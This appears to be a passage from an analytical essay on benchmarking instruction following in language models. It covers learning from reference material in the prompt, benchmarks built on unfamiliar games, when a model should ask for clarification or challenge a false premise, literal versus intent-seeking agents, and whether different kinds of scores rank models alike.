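Training can improve how well a model uses reference material in its prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 prompts with dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar, and rewarded it for overlap with the correct translation. On five languages missing from this training, its average score rose from 18 to 27 out of 100. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts lowered the score from 18 to 9, although it gave the better result on language varieties the model had trained on. Fine-tuning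 therefore taught the model particular tasks at the expense of learning from the prompt. The five languages aren't equally new to the model, however, and Guarani, for instance, is probably in the pretraining data. The experiment also doesn't show whether the grammar passages contributed anything.

### Do general benchmarks already cover this?

There is a good argument that modern benchmarks already test whether a model can follow a task description. Testers usually run them zero-shot, with a written question and a required form of answer, so a model that couldn't act on a description would fail nearly all of them. Withheld tasks were originally meant to show whether a user could get a task done without collecting examples and training a model, and people now do this every day. On this view, a special test of unfamiliar definitions would add little to a good general benchmark.

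Tests of unfamiliar games support the argument. The research group Epoch AI has models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, with the rulebook supplied. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed far below an expert however often they played. Epoch AI's newer *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human player and occasionally matched the best. Models play eight practice rounds and take notes before the two rounds that count, so the test doesn't measure rule reading alone.

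ARC-AGI-3 gives players no written rules, so they have to work them out by acting in a small game world. R&D World reports that every frontier system scored below 1% at launch, and that Astra has since scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally needs about as many actions as a person.

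The best models, then, can probably do some tasks they haven't practised. But these results don't show whether a model can accurately apply a long written definition at the first attempt. A game shows a player the result of each move, whereas someone who asks for a contract under an unfamiliar set of regulations may not notice which clause the model overlooked. A model's prior knowledge can also make this ability hard to measure. In one of the AllSpark Team's checks, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing the document. After the team changed the names and numbers in the standard, the model scored nearly zero from memory. An ordinary benchmark would have counted the first answers as a success, whether or not the model could have followed the document.

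The CL-bench scores above come from models other than Astra, so we can't determine from them how much of this weakness remains. Running Astra on CL-bench and reporting both the share of criteria met and the share of tasks solved would be more informative than running another general benchmark.

### Requests that need a question or a correction

Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to follow a user's implicit intentions as well as explicit ones. Most later tests treat the prompt as containing everything the model needs. If an IFEval prompt asked for at least 400 words about "the bank", a model that asked whether the user meant a river bank or the business would fail the length check, while one that guessed wrong would pass if it wrote enough words.

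*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models given underspecified questions often commit to one interpretation and answer it confidently. When told to ask for clarification, the models did so for every question or asked something too vague to help. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so failing to notice the ambiguity may not be the main problem.

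Li, Wu and Meng train the two skills with separate rewards. One depends on whether the question was really ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how useful the user's reply was:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

A second, fixed model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A vague question that produces an uninformative reply has a gain of about zero.

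It is harder for a tester to decide when a model *should* ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely ask about ambiguous wording, often because a more precise instruction wouldn't have changed what they did. If answering a question causes the user 1 unit of trouble, a wrong guess causes 5, and one reading of the request is 90% likely, then guessing causes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units on average. The model should therefore guess, even though the request is ambiguous. If that reading is only 70% likely, guessing causes 1.5 units on average, and the model should ask. A benchmark that labels requests only as clear or ambiguous would give both requests the same label.

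False premises, which InstructGPT's labelers already had to watch for, are easier to score because testers can check whether a claim is true. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote questions about health, science and general knowledge that assume a claim with varying degrees of confidence. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions and were only 2% to 11% more accurate than models without reasoning. Their answers also varied with how strongly the question expressed the assumption.

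A model that disputes every premise would get full marks on a test with only false premises, so the test needs true ones as well. Models do sometimes dispute true premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of a question's assumptions makes models worse at ordinary question answering.

### Following the letter

Sometimes a request is clear and its premises are true, but doing exactly what it says still isn't what the user wants. This differs from the problem of conflicting instructions because the user has given only one instruction.

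*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on requirements that users expect but never state. In one example, a user at a medical appointment says "Turn on Do Not Disturb". The benchmark treats silencing the phone completely as a possible mistake, because the user may still need to hear from emergency contacts. A program that checked the phone's settings only against the words of the request would pass an agent that did this. Such expectations can be debatable, since some people would want complete silence and would resent an agent that made exceptions.

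*SynthDCB* shows more clearly how much a model loses when users leave things out. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate fell by 36.3 points, from about 81% to 45%, when implicit instructions replaced those in template wording. The accuracy of its device settings and answers fell less, by 22.8 and 14.4 points, so it still did much of what the user wanted. Some of the failures may be unavoidable, because the benchmark removes details from the request but keeps the original targets, and even a thoughtful person might not guess them all.

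Under the "letter and spirit" rule in a developer's behaviour specification, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), an assistant should consider both the literal wording of an instruction and the intent behind it. If the intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate". This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't settle what the model should do, and it is a poor basis for a score because almost any sensible response could satisfy it.

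*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) makes the choice testable by including a deliberately literal agent. The agent works on a project for its owner and must treat the owner's explicit requests as the complete specification. It may read the project's documents only to find where to make a requested change, and it must leave other defects alone, even when fixing them would improve the project. Comparing it with an agent that tries to infer the owner's aims would show what the owner loses when an agent follows requests literally.

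The literal agent isn't obviously worse, since a programmer who asks for one change may have good reasons to want nothing else touched. To score either agent, the testers must decide in advance what the owner really wants and give the agent enough evidence to discover it. It would help if the same person wrote the request and the criteria, as in AdvancedIF.

### Would withheld tasks and constraints rank models alike?

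If they would, the change of test lost little. The AllSpark Team's experiment includes both kinds of score for a single model. The team rewrote 3,515 public documents so that a model could not answer questions about them from memory. It fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on a much larger model's answers to such questions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for the share of criteria it met.

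| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | 13.7 | 22.8 | 24.6 |
| IFBench | 57.7 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| IFEval | 94.2 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| AdvancedIF | 59.6 | 62.9 | 65.1 |

The starting model passed 94% of IFEval but solved only 14% of CL-bench, so a high constraint score doesn't guarantee success with new material. Fine-tuning then raised the scores on both CL-bench and IFBench. The two tests may share a skill, or the model may have become better at reasoning, since it was imitating a stronger model and its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, also rose by 16 points. In the last stage, the CL-bench and IFBench scores moved in opposite directions, but the changes were small enough to be chance.

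Three stages of one model can't establish a correlation across models. A proper study would score many models on newly written tasks and newly written constraints, with several wordings of each and no worked examples. It would also have to distinguish failing to follow an instruction from being unable to do the task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) makes this distinction for small models, much as the label-reversal tests do, by giving each input once with the usual instruction and once with an unusual one.

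The study would also need a measure of general ability, because stronger models tend to do better on everything. If x is the score on new tasks, y the score on constraints and z general ability, the correlation that remains after allowing for z is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose scores on two tests, x and y, have a correlation of 0.85, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, z (the numbers are invented). After controlling for z, the correlation between x and y is 0.04/0.19, or about 0.2. The two tests would rank a mixed group of models similarly, but among equally capable models, a score on one would barely predict the score on the other. The sample should therefore include several versions of the same model.
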